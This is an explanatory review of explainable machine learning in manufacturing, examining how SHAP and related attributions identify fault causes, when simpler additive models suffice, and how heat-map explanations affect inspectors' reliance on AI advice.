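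*LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) instead looks for changes in how much each pump or valve affects the sensors. The method learns these effects from healthy recordings, then estimates them again from recent data. If a command to the first pump now raises the tank level less than it used to, that pump or its connected parts need inspecting. In a simulation with two pumps and three tank-level sensors, one pump lost 40 or 60 percent of its effectiveness. After 20 minutes, the method had identified the faulty pump in 113 of 120 recordings. A comparison method, which used the same type of model but matched its prediction errors to the pumps' healthy effects, identified the pump in 89.

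The simulation suited the method because the pump commands varied independently and no controller reacted to the tank levels. Niggemann notes that under feedback control, a model can predict accurately without revealing each actuator's separate effect. In the controlled Tennessee Eastman process, the actuator the method picked out for one fault was on a path affected by the fault but was not the root cause.

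### Changing one moulding setting at a time

Muaz and colleagues tested attributions against known causes on a real machine. They used 77 combinations of six settings: 64 moved all six up or down at once, 12 moved a single setting to its highest or lowest value, and one left all six in the middle of their ranges. They took the part weight at the middle settings as the target. If a part had the wrong weight when only the mould temperature had been changed, a correct explanation should rank mould temperature first.

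They compared SHAP with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For SHAP, a setting's score was the absolute value of its attribution. For ICE, they ran the model with each of the setting's five experimental values, keeping the part's other settings unchanged, and used the standard deviation of the five predictions as the score.

ICE ranked packing time first for every part, whichever setting had changed. SHAP ranked the changed setting first in every case but one, a change in cooling time with the random forest. The result held over ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Muaz and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a random forest that predicted the flatness of the part. ICE again ranked packing time first for every part, while SHAP's scores shifted towards the setting that had changed.

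They conclude that SHAP is better for finding causes because it accounts for interactions between settings. The experiment did contain strong interactions. The random forest predicted that raising the packing pressure from 347 to 453 bar would add 0.12 grams at a melt temperature of 220 °C but only 0.05 grams at 247 °C. However, the difference between the two methods can be explained without interactions.

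In an invented model without interactions, the change in weight is 5 × packing time + 1 × mould temperature. Each setting can be −1, 0 or 1, with 0 as the middle. For a part made with mould temperature at 1 and packing time at 0, the SHAP values measured against the middle settings are 1 for mould temperature and 0 for packing time. The ICE score, which sweeps each setting over its whole range, is about 4.1 for packing time and 0.8 for mould temperature.

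The ICE score measures which setting could alter the weight most, whereas SHAP measures what made this part different from the background. The ICE score does not use the part's own value of the setting it is scoring, so it cannot detect that this setting has changed. An operator who wants the quickest way to correct the weight might still prefer the ICE score. Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting packing time would change the weight. They warn, without having tested it, that the adjustment might spoil another property of the part if packing time was not the cause.

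ICE curves would have done much better if the team had compared the prediction at the part's own value for each setting with the prediction at that setting's middle value. In the invented example, this gives 1 for mould temperature and 0 for packing time, as SHAP does. In the experiment, every unchanged setting was already at its middle value and would have scored zero, so this method would have identified the changed setting whenever the model predicted any effect from it. The comparison is therefore evidence only against the team's way of summarising ICE curves.

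The test was also easy in other ways. The settings were uncorrelated, unlike those in ordinary production records, so the attribution for one setting's effect could not be split with another, as it is with the two thermometers. Only one setting changed at a time, so each case had an obvious right answer. When a part is made with three unusual settings, a defect may have no single cause, and interactions between the settings would make it harder to explain.

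Of the 20 parts made with each combination of settings, 6 went into the test set and most of the others into training, so every test part had the same settings as parts in the training data. For the 12 combinations with a single change, the 72 test parts had only 12 different sets of inputs. The very low prediction error therefore does not show how the models would perform on a new combination.

Finally, the model could represent only the machine settings as causes. If damp pellets or a worn valve made a part too light, the model would still predict the normal weight for those settings. SHAP would explain that prediction quickly and faithfully, but it would not explain the defect.

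### Finding faults in crimped wires

Crimping joins a metal terminal to a stranded wire by squeezing the terminal around it. A machine records the force during each squeeze, because measuring the strength of the joint directly would destroy it. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, recorded 1,617 force curves from two sizes of wire. Of these, 805 came from good joints, 515 from joints where the team had cut off one to three strands, and 297 from joints where they had stripped the wire to the wrong length so that the terminal closed on insulation.

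A random forest trained on 1,293 curves, each with 500 force readings, correctly classified 95.9 percent of the other 324. Of its 13 errors, 6 were good joints classified as defective, 4 were defects classified as good, and 3 were defects assigned the wrong type. The four missed defects were so slight that a commercial force monitor had missed them too.

The team computed attributions with TreeSHAP and averaged them over four phases of the squeeze, because a single force reading means little to an operator. The tool first touches and aligns the terminal (the centring phase), then rolls the terminal's sides around the wire, compresses the strands, and releases them so that the metal springs back. The system colours the force curve by phase to show where the evidence for a defect lies.

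To check the attributions, the team replaced or removed parts of the curves and retrained the model. They tried 14 combinations of phases and three ways of removing the data, which made 42 models. They also asked two experts to rate how clearly each phase indicates each defect, from 0 (no influence) to 3 (significant influence).

| Phase (number of readings) | Missing strands: average attribution, in thousandths | Missing strands: expert ratings | Crimped insulation: average attribution, in thousandths | Crimped insulation: expert ratings | Accuracy after retraining without the phase |
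|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring (75) | 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 94.8–95.4% |
| Rolling in (75) | 2.0 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 3 and 2 | 95.4% |
| Compression (195) | 1.7 | 3 and 3 | 2.7 | 3 and 1 | 86.1% |
| Springback (155) | 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 95.4% |

Removing compression increased the number of errors from 13 to 45, while removing any other phase added only two to four. This supports the high attributions for compression, although that phase also contains the most readings. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the phases' unequal lengths may have affected the result.

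Removing one phase at a time can understate a phase's importance, as happened with springback. The team judged springback irrelevant because its attributions were low and removing it barely affected accuracy. But removing both springback and compression lowered accuracy to between 79.0 and 80.6 percent, well below the 86.1 percent with only compression removed. Springback evidently contains some of the same information as compression, which the model can use when compression is missing.

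For missing strands, both experts rated the compression phase highest, because fewer strands offer less resistance, and gave the rolling-in phase ratings of 0 and 1. The average attribution per reading, however, was highest for rolling in. Multiplying each average by the number of readings in the phase gives a total of about 0.33 for compression and about 0.15 for rolling in, which matches the experts' order. An operator would therefore see a different phase highlighted depending on whether the software adds or averages the attributions.

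For crimped insulation, the experts also disagreed with each other. One rated both rolling in and compression at 3, while the other rated rolling in at 2 and compression at 1. They explained that insulation adds resistance as the terminal rolls in, then softens under pressure, so the effect can appear on either side of the boundary between the two phases. In the team's example display, compression was the most prominent phase and springback was second, although both experts had rated springback at 0.

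Hofmann and colleagues say the experts confirmed the model's findings, and suggest that where the display differed from the experts, the model may have detected relationships that people overlook. That is possible, but the comparison cannot reveal a mistake if agreement counts as confirmation and disagreement as discovery. Two experts are also too few to serve as a reliable standard when they differ by two points on a four-point scale.

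Even a perfect attribution would only show where on the curve the evidence lies. Strands may be missing because a blade cuts too deep or because the weight of the cable reel has deformed the wire. The predicted defect type is more useful to a technician than the highlighted phase, but someone still has to inspect the blade to find out whether it is the cause.

### Using attributions to repair a model

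Attributions are better suited to correcting the model than to finding the cause of a defect, because a developer needs to know what the model used, whether or not it caused the fault. Jutte and Odyurt used attributions this way when they found that their fault detector relied mainly on the local level of the current. They had split the signal into five components that an engineer can recognise: local level, peaks, scale, slow variation and fast variation. With only five components, they could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

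The level's attribution dropped where the model made mistakes. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer stretch of signal would often include several levels and so be less ambiguous. They doubled the window from 100 to 200 readings and then to 400, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points each time. As they had expected, the level's attributions also became larger and less variable.

This is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, but it does not show that the developers needed attributions. Automatic tuning might have found the longer window by trying several lengths, and Jutte and Odyurt left that comparison for future work. They also measured the improvement on the same few recordings in which they had found the weakness, so new recordings would be a stronger test.

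Explanations can also expose a model that has learned from the measurement procedure. Becker, Niemietz and Bergs (2025), in *Explainable neural network for time series-based condition monitoring in sheet metal shearing*, studied a press that cuts parts out of sheet metal with a punch. They trained a model to separate the factors behind variations in the punch's force, then examined which factors a second network used to estimate wear. One factor reflected wear, and another reflected interventions to take measurements. A wear estimate that relies on these interventions could look accurate in the study but fail on a press that nobody stops to measure. The analysis helped the team detect such biased models.

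### Checks a plant can run

The most informative check is to create faults on purpose. Engineers can change one setting within safe limits, make a small batch of parts, and record whether the explanation ranks that setting first. They should then change two settings together, and leave the controllers on if they will be on during production. The trial should also include a fault whose cause is not among the model's inputs, such as a different batch of material, to see what the system reports when it cannot identify the cause.

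Cyberattacks on test plants give some idea of how well attribution works on complicated equipment, because the attacked devices are known. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found the right device for 14 of 21 detected attacks. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the three devices its method ranked highest included none of the attacked devices in 14 of 36 attacks on a water treatment testbed. A plant with similar results could use attributions to decide where to look first, but not to rule out any device.

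If a fault would be too dangerous or expensive to create, developers can add a pattern to the data instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes tests that add a watermark or other known change to training images and reassign the labels to match, so that developers know which part of the image the model should depend on. These tests measure only faithfulness, because the watermark causes nothing in the real world.

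Engineers should test what the current model uses by replacing the highest-ranked inputs with realistic values, leaving the model unchanged, and comparing the effect with that of replacing randomly chosen inputs. To test whether an input contains information that the others lack, they should remove it and retrain the model, as Hofmann and colleagues did. The retrained model may rely on different inputs, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the original model used. Engineers should also remove correlated inputs both together and separately, or they will miss cases like springback.

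Repeating the calculation on the same part with different random seeds shows how much of the ranking is sampling error. If the top-ranked sensor changes between good parts made under the same conditions, the attribution is responding to ordinary noise. Recordings from before a known fault can also reveal false attributions. In *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), older statistical methods marked several variables of the Tennessee Eastman process as disturbed before the disturbance had begun.

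Engineers should then retrain the model several times, with different starting values and different samples of the data, and compare the attributions. They should compare only models of similar accuracy. When Muaz and colleagues trained their neural network ten times, two runs got stuck with errors more than ten times those of the best run. Equally accurate models can still give different attributions, as CatBoost and XGBoost did for heating power in the study of moulded car parts. In that case the data does not show which attribution is right, and the operator's screen should not present either as the cause. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all rely on the same symptom of the defect instead of its cause.

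None of these calculations can replace changing the suspected cause and measuring the product. Engineers can switch between the old and new settings in random order, so that they do not mistake a slow drift in the machine for an improvement. Even a real cause may matter less than they would expect from its rank, as the implantation step did at the chip factory in Lenzburg.

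## Would a simpler model remove the need for a separate explanation?

Some models need no separate explanation program, because calculating a prediction also gives each input's contribution. These contributions don't change if the calculation is repeated. Such models often predict almost as well as complex ones when the inputs are a few machine settings, but they are much less suited to images and long sensor recordings. Like any other model, they can also rely on a symptom of a defect instead of its cause.

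### Models that list their own contributions

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If it adds 0.05 grams for each second of packing, a part packed two seconds longer than the reference part gets an extra 0.10 grams from packing time. This is also the exact Shapley value, because the settings don't interact, so the order in which they change makes no difference.

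In a short decision tree, the reason for a prediction is the few splits that led to it. A rule list is a series of if–then statements, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. It might flag a part if packing pressure is below 300 bar, otherwise flag it if melt temperature is below 220 °C, and otherwise pass it. An operator can read the reason directly from a tree or rule list, although neither gives a number for each input.

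An additive model replaces the fixed coefficients with curves, so that weight can rise with packing time and then level off. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs:

prediction = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for two inputs, which software can display as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves and tables from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the software, notes that an EBM predicts quickly because it only looks up values and adds them. With six machine settings, there are at most six curves and 15 tables, so a prediction takes at most 21 lookups, and the values the model looks up are the explanation.

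Santos, Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Glass-box modeling for quality assessment of resistance spot welding joints*, used an EBM to predict how much force a spot weld can bear from the welding current, the welding time and the force on the electrodes. The average weld held 4.598 kilonewtons, and the minimum for an acceptable weld was 5.93. For one weld made in 0.06 seconds, the model added 1.375 to the average for the high current and subtracted 0.567 for the short time. The electrode force and three pair terms together subtracted another 0.052, giving a prediction of 5.354. The weld failed at 5.500. An engineer can see at once that the short welding time was the main reason for the low prediction.

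Developers can also make an ordinary boosting model additive by limiting it to shallow trees. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert such models into this form. A tree with two levels of splits tests at most two inputs on the path to any leaf, so hundreds of these trees add up to a set of single-input curves and two-input tables. The team found that the restriction sometimes improved predictions on new data.

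### The argument for simple models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the complex model computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

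This applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to imitate the first. Exact Shapley values correctly summarise one prediction without imitating the model, although they hide interactions between inputs. Rudin would call such results "summary statistics" and reserve "explanation" for something that shows how the model works.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. In the main example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Much larger improvements came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, which was easier with a readable model. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this advantage, but Rudin gives no figures for the improvement.

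According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin's strictest proposal is that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rejecting a moulded part is rarely such a decision, so for most production models the choice between a black box and an interpretable model is economic.

### Interactions, raw signals and uncertain curves

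The usual reply is that industrial processes are too complicated for simple models. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that an additive model without pair terms cannot represent interactions and may predict less accurately as a result. Pair terms capture interactions between two inputs, but not an effect that appears only when three settings change together. Fifty sensors also have 1,225 possible pairs, too many for anyone to inspect.

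Simpler models are harder to apply to raw signals. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones, while neural networks do better with very large datasets and poorly defined inputs. A pixel in a camera image is poorly defined in this sense. A scratch could be anywhere in the image, so a curve relating one pixel's brightness to the chance of a scratch would be meaningless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

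Engineers can summarize a pressure recording in a few meaningful numbers, such as its peak and average, and give those to an additive model. The model remains readable, but it cannot detect a fault that leaves those numbers unchanged.

Even a readable model can be ambiguous. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) warns that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. The earlier moulding model, 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab*, can also be written as −1 + 6*a* + 4*b* + 4(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½). For a part with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the first version assigns 4 units to packing time, 2 to melt temperature and 4 to the pair. The second assigns them 6, 4 and 1, with a constant of −1. Both versions always give the same prediction, which is 10 for this part, so the software has to choose a convention for dividing it.

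Correlated inputs cause a worse ambiguity. The three models of the matching thermometers were all linear, so reading their coefficients would not show which thermometer the prediction should be attributed to.

### How much accuracy is lost on factory data?

Some studies assume, without testing it, that a simpler model would be less accurate. *Comparative Study of Machine Learning Models for Optimal Prediction of Printed-Line Features* compares four complex models for 3D printing but leaves out linear and polynomial models on the grounds that they cannot capture the process.

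Muaz and colleagues tested a linear model on their moulding data. Ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small to avoid overfitting, predicted part weight with an average error of 0.0056 grams, the fourth best of seven models. The random forest did best at 0.0037 grams, followed by gradient boosting at 0.0039 and the neural network at 0.0051. XGBoost, which is also a form of gradient boosting, did worse than ridge regression, at 0.0091. The large difference between the two gradient-boosting models suggests that tuning mattered at least as much as the type of model.

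The test also favoured the forest because every combination of settings in it had appeared in training, so the forest could largely reproduce the average weight for each one. Ridge regression had to fit all 77 combinations with six coefficients and a constant. A fairer test would keep whole combinations out of training, and it might narrow or reverse the gap.

The linear model's accuracy also casts doubt on the strong interactions that the forest predicted between melt temperature and packing pressure. In 64 of the 77 combinations, every setting was above or below its middle value. An interaction that shifted the weight by 0.02 grams would have left a linear model with an error of about that size in all 64, unless other interactions cancelled it. The forest predicted that packing pressure would have its largest effect at 220 °C, but the team had used that temperature only with the other settings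 at their middle values, so the forest was predicting weights for combinations that nobody had tried.

Whether the gap of 0.0019 grams matters depends on how the plant uses the prediction. The parts weighed about 12 grams, and Muaz and colleagues treat changes of around 0.1 grams, about 50 times the gap, as significant. Suppose a plant's part weights were spread evenly over the experiment's range of about 0.49 grams, and it rejected every part predicted to weigh less than some limit. The share of parts wrongly accepted or rejected would equal the average error divided by the range, which is about 11 parts per 1,000 with ridge regression and 8 with the forest. Nearly all of these parts would be within a few hundredths of a gram of the limit, so the difference between the models would matter only if the limit were strict or many parts weighed close to it.

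The gap would matter even less for choosing which setting to adjust. In the team's test, which changed only one setting, a linear model would have ranked that setting first whenever its coefficient was not zero.

A linear model was much less accurate on spot welds than an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Santos and colleagues tested 242 welds, one for each combination of 11 currents, 11 welding times and two electrode forces. The EBM had a mean squared error of 0.031, compared with 0.033 for gradient boosting, 0.042 for deep learning and 0.118 for the linear model. Raising the current strengthens the weld up to a point and then weakens it as molten metal bursts out, so its effect has to be modelled with a curve. The team estimated a 67 percent probability that the EBM and gradient boosting were equally accurate for practical purposes. This was a laboratory experiment with one type of steel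 and only three inputs, which suits an additive model like the EBM.

In a newer comparison, *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) monitored the vibration of a valve in a pilot dairy plant. Their EBM classified every test record correctly, but this is little evidence of accuracy. They had labelled a record as abnormal whenever its overall vibration was at or below 0.5 mm/s, and that measurement was among the model's inputs, so the model only had to rediscover the threshold. Their resource measurements are more useful. On a small computer in the plant, the EBM needed the least memory, energy and running time of the supervised models.

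In *Real-time IIoT-driven machine failure forecasting for industry 4.0*, complex models clearly outperformed simpler ones on data from a Bosch production line. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random defective part above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. XGBoost scored 0.97 and TabNet, a deep network for tables, scored 0.95, but a single decision tree scored only 0.79. A linear model scored 0.47, worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with how the study trained or evaluated it. The study did not test an additive model, so it does not show how much of the gap one could have closed.

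Broader benchmarks suggest that additive models lose some accuracy, though less than linear ones. *TabArena* (2025) compares models on many kinds of tabular datasets, not specifically factory data. After tuning, the best method for each dataset had on average 14.4 percent less error than the EBM, 8.3 percent less than LightGBM and 30.6 percent less than the linear model.

Complex models' lead has grown since then. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on the same benchmark for a neural network trained in advance on other tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that an earlier version outperformed standard boosting models on a private collection of more than 100 tasks, some of them from manufacturing. Both reports come from the model's developers. Rudin's claim that algorithms barely differ on structured data therefore needs checking against current models for each new task.

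### Fewer sensors do not make a network readable

Developers can also simplify a model by reducing its inputs. Rottenwalter, Tilly and Owolabi (2025) did this in *Improving Industrial Injection Molding Processes with Explainable AI for Quality Classification*, for a recurrent network that classifies moulded plastic boxes as good or bad. The network took 19 machine signals as input. The team ranked these signals with SHAP, LIME and a version of Grad-CAM adapted to recurrent networks, then retrained the network with the nine signals that the three methods had selected most often, and again with six.

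| Inputs | Average accuracy over 10 runs | Standard deviation | Time to classify all the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 86.8% | 11.1 points | 14.20 s |
| 9 | 91.3% | 5.8 points | 13.26 s |
| 6 | 84.7% | 9.2 points | 12.33 s |

Rottenwalter and colleagues conclude that choosing nine inputs improved the model, but the 4.5-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. They did only ten runs with each set of inputs, and accuracy with all 19 ranged from 68 to 99 percent. They also did not try nine randomly chosen inputs, which would have shown whether the explanations helped.

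The validation data may have made all three models look better than they were. The team recorded 1,171 moulding cycles, with a reading every 10 milliseconds, and split each cycle into four slices by taking every fourth reading. This produced 4,684 slices, in nearly identical sets of four, which the team randomly divided between training and validation. If they did not keep the four slices of each cycle together, about 96 percent of the validation slices had at least one sibling in the training data, and a network could score well by recognising a cycle from the training data.

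Prediction time fell by 7 percent with nine inputs and 13 percent with six, a saving of less than half a millisecond per recording. A large saving was unlikely because most of the network's computation takes place between its internal units, so removing ten inputs eliminates only about 2 percent of the multiplications at each time step.

The team did not report how long the explanations took, but using fewer inputs could save far more time on explanations than on predictions. Suppose a program calculates exact Shapley values, treating each signal's whole recording as one input and using 40 background recordings. At the prediction speeds in the table, an explanation would take almost 18 hours with 19 signals, about a minute with nine and seven seconds with six. The gradient-based version of SHAP that the team used would speed up much less, because its number of passes through the model does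 not depend on the number of inputs.

The three methods also differed on which signals mattered. Clamping force was among SHAP's top signals in all ten runs, but among Grad-CAM's in only three. Contact force was never among SHAP's, but was among Grad-CAM's in five runs and LIME's in four. Adding up the selections produces a single list without resolving these differences. The model with six inputs is also still a recurrent network, so an operator would need a separate explanation for each prediction.

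### Training a simple model to copy a complex one

A simple model can also learn from a complex one. This is particularly useful for controllers, because past records rarely show what the best action would have been. A learned controller can supply an action for every situation, and a simple model can learn to imitate those actions.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, tried this with data from Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. If a farm produces more or less than it has sold, it pays or earns a price known only after each 15-minute period. The controller can reduce output when the grid has too much power. The team trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, then trained short decision trees and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) to copy its actions. They tested all the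 models in a simulation using six months of real data.

| Controller | Share of variation in the network's actions reproduced | Average cost per megawatt and period | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | €3.22 | – |
| Price-threshold rule | – | €1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, three levels | 45% | €0.75 | 77% |
| EBM, 15 terms | 61% | €0.36 | 89% |
| EBM, 7 terms selected with expert input | 57% | €0.63 | 80% |
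| Same 7 terms, trained to favour valuable actions | 57% | €0.58 | 82% |
| Original neural network | – | €0.21 | 93% |

The copies worked well as controllers even though they imitated the network poorly. Even LightGBM, a complex model, reproduced only 72 percent of the variation in the network's actions. Many of the differences evidently cost little money, so the team trained the last EBM to copy most closely the actions that earned more than the threshold rule would have.

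The team could correct the model because they could read it. The 15-term EBM had learned to increase output if the farm had already produced more than it had sold in that period, and to reduce it if the farm had produced less. This made sense while the controller was deliberately holding back output. At other times, it would have made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecasting error, whatever the grid needed. The team replaced this term with one that also depends on the forecasting error. This and the other changes made to keep every term justifiable raised the average cost from €0.36 to €0.63, so most of the added cost of interpretability came from simplifying the EBM, not from replacing the neural network.

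### Which model to choose

A plant with a modest number of settings or summary measurements should first train a linear model and an additive model, and compare them with the best complex model on production data from weeks after the training period. If the simpler models' extra errors cost less than maintaining and checking a separate explanation program, the plant doesn't need the program, though it still needs experiments to establish causes. Speed is seldom the deciding factor, since TreeSHAP already explains small tree models in milliseconds.

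A complex model with post-hoc explanations makes more sense for images, for long recordings that nobody knows how to summarise, and for rare defects where better detection saves significant money. For example, no additive model of the pixels would be useful for the Pirelli inspection system, which finds bubbles in laser images of tyres.

Training a simple model to imitate a complex one is less useful for quality prediction, because a simple model can usually learn directly from the measured quality of past parts. For a controller, imitation is worth trying if the plant has a good simulation. The plant should then run the simple copy in place of the original controller, so that the contributions shown on the screen are the ones that determined the action.

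## Do explanations help operators make better decisions?

Explanations can help people make better decisions, but most of the benefit of AI advice comes from the prediction itself. In the best factory experiment, workers made far fewer mistakes when a heat map showed which part of a circuit board looked defective. In laboratory experiments with images of chocolate bars, highlights helped when they marked the fault but did harm when they marked the wrong place. All of these experiments tested visual inspection, which differs in important ways from adjusting a machine.

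### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will give good advice, while reliance is the behaviour of following that advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, which is easier than checking decisions, but a higher score is not a success in itself, because an operator who becomes more willing to follow every prediction will also accept more of the wrong ones. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) describes the goal as calibration, an idea from earlier research on automation, which means that operators should trust a system only as much as its performance deserves.

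For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to reject a part, the effect of reliance on accuracy follows from a simple formula:

share of correct decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of correct predictions, *a* is the share of correct predictions that the operator follows, and *b* is the share of wrong predictions that the operator overrules. Suppose a model is right about 90 of every 100 parts (*p* = 0.9). An operator who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions. An operator who follows 95 percent of the correct predictions (*a* = 0.95) and overrules half of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.5) makes 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 correct decisions, which is hardly better.

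Suppose an explanation raises *a* to 99 percent but lowers *b* to 20 percent. The operator then makes 89.1 + 2 = 91.1 correct decisions out of 100, so accuracy improves even though the operator catches fewer of the model's mistakes. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy would not show that decline. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed defect may cost far more than re-inspecting a good part.

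Agreeing with a model does not prove that a person relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, therefore considers the person's first answer. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping a right answer against wrong advice counts as correct self-reliance. The review found little research on which of the competing measures is valid across fields.

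### Heat maps in an electronics factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards on a computer and approved or rejected each one. 172 of the boards were good, and 28 had defects such as a missing or wrong component.

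All the workers saw an image of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. The team told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. It also showed some of them, chosen at random, a heat map of the areas where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Everyone had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

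The 56 participants were all the workers available on one shift. The team excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years of work experience and made 9,600 assessments in total. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected.

| Result | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
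|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. On average, a worker who saw only the score missed about five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight good boards, while a worker with heat maps missed two and rejected about one. The heat maps did not slow the workers down.

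The heat maps also helped workers overrule wrong advice, but this accounts for little of the gain. Going by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers with heat maps made roughly ten fewer mistakes each, nearly all of them on boards that the AI had judged correctly. Workers who saw only the score were much less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they rejected good advice.

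Workers with heat maps beat the AI alone by less than one percentage point on average, although 73 percent of them did better than it did. A factory that just followed the AI's score would have got nearly the same result on these images. Human inspectors may be more useful when conditions change, and Senoner and colleagues point out that dust or different lighting can cause wrong predictions.

The experiment is strong evidence that showing the location of a suspected defect helps, but weaker evidence that workers need to understand how a model reasons, because a plain arrow might have worked as well. Heat maps also improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when the team repeated the task with people recruited online. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on knowledge of the product, although the team had expected experts to check the heat map against their own knowledge.

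The 14 percent defect rate was higher than workers would normally see, and a 35-minute session cannot show whether they would still check the heat maps carefully after months of use. Two of the researchers have since moved to EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers, though the team had registered its hypotheses in advance.

In a second, less reassuring experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. With heat maps, they followed 82.1 percent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 percent without, but overruled only 50.8 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7 percent. The second difference may be chance, since the AI was wrong about only five X-rays. Still, as in the invented example, accuracy rose while people caught fewer of the model's mistakes.

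### When the highlight marks the wrong place

The electronics-factory results do not separate accurate heat maps from misleading ones. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied this difference directly in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* by simulating the AI and deciding in advance when it would be wrong. Their two experiments at the Dresden University of Technology each used 30 volunteers from the university's participant pool rather than factory inspectors.

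Participants looked at images of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small fault. A message first told them whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. They had five seconds to examine the mould and give their own answer. In one half of each experiment they saw only the message, and in the other half a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI flagged one. The first experiment used six kinds of fault and 90 images in each half. The second used only fractures, the hardest fault to see, and 150 images in each half.

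The AI and its boxes were both right in 70 percent of cases. In 10 percent, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar. In the remaining 20 percent, the AI missed a fault or reported one that did not exist.

| Case | Share of images | Errors in experiment 1, without and with boxes | Errors in experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found and correctly marked | 47% | 19.3% and 5.0% | 32.7% and 1.9% |
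| Fault found but wrong place marked | 10% | 17.2% and 27.4% | 29.3% and 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the AI | 10% | 23.3% and 25.9% | 43.1% and 50.9% |
| Good chocolate, no alarm | 23% | 1.9% and 1.1% | 2.8% and 2.2% |
| Good chocolate, false alarm | 10% | 7.9% and 8.1% | 9.5% and 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Correct boxes nearly eliminated errors in the second experiment, while misplaced boxes almost doubled them. Across all the images, the boxes cut errors from 24.3 to 12.5 percent and the average answer time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But this overall benefit depends on the mix of cases Müller and colleagues chose. If all five cases had been equally common, the boxes would not have changed the error rate.

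When the box was in the wrong place, the message was still right, so anyone who followed it would have answered correctly. But in the second experiment, the misplaced boxes led participants to reject the AI's correct verdict more than half of the time.

Eye tracking suggests why. When a box marked an intact bar, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked directly at the fault in 54 percent of these trials, compared with 75 percent without a box. Many apparently checked the box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the whole mould was fine. Few skipped the search entirely, but search times varied widely between participants.

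The same habit helped with false alarms. Participants checked the marked bar, saw it was intact and approved the mould about a second faster, without making more errors. This matters for factories with a low alarm threshold, where most alarms may be false.

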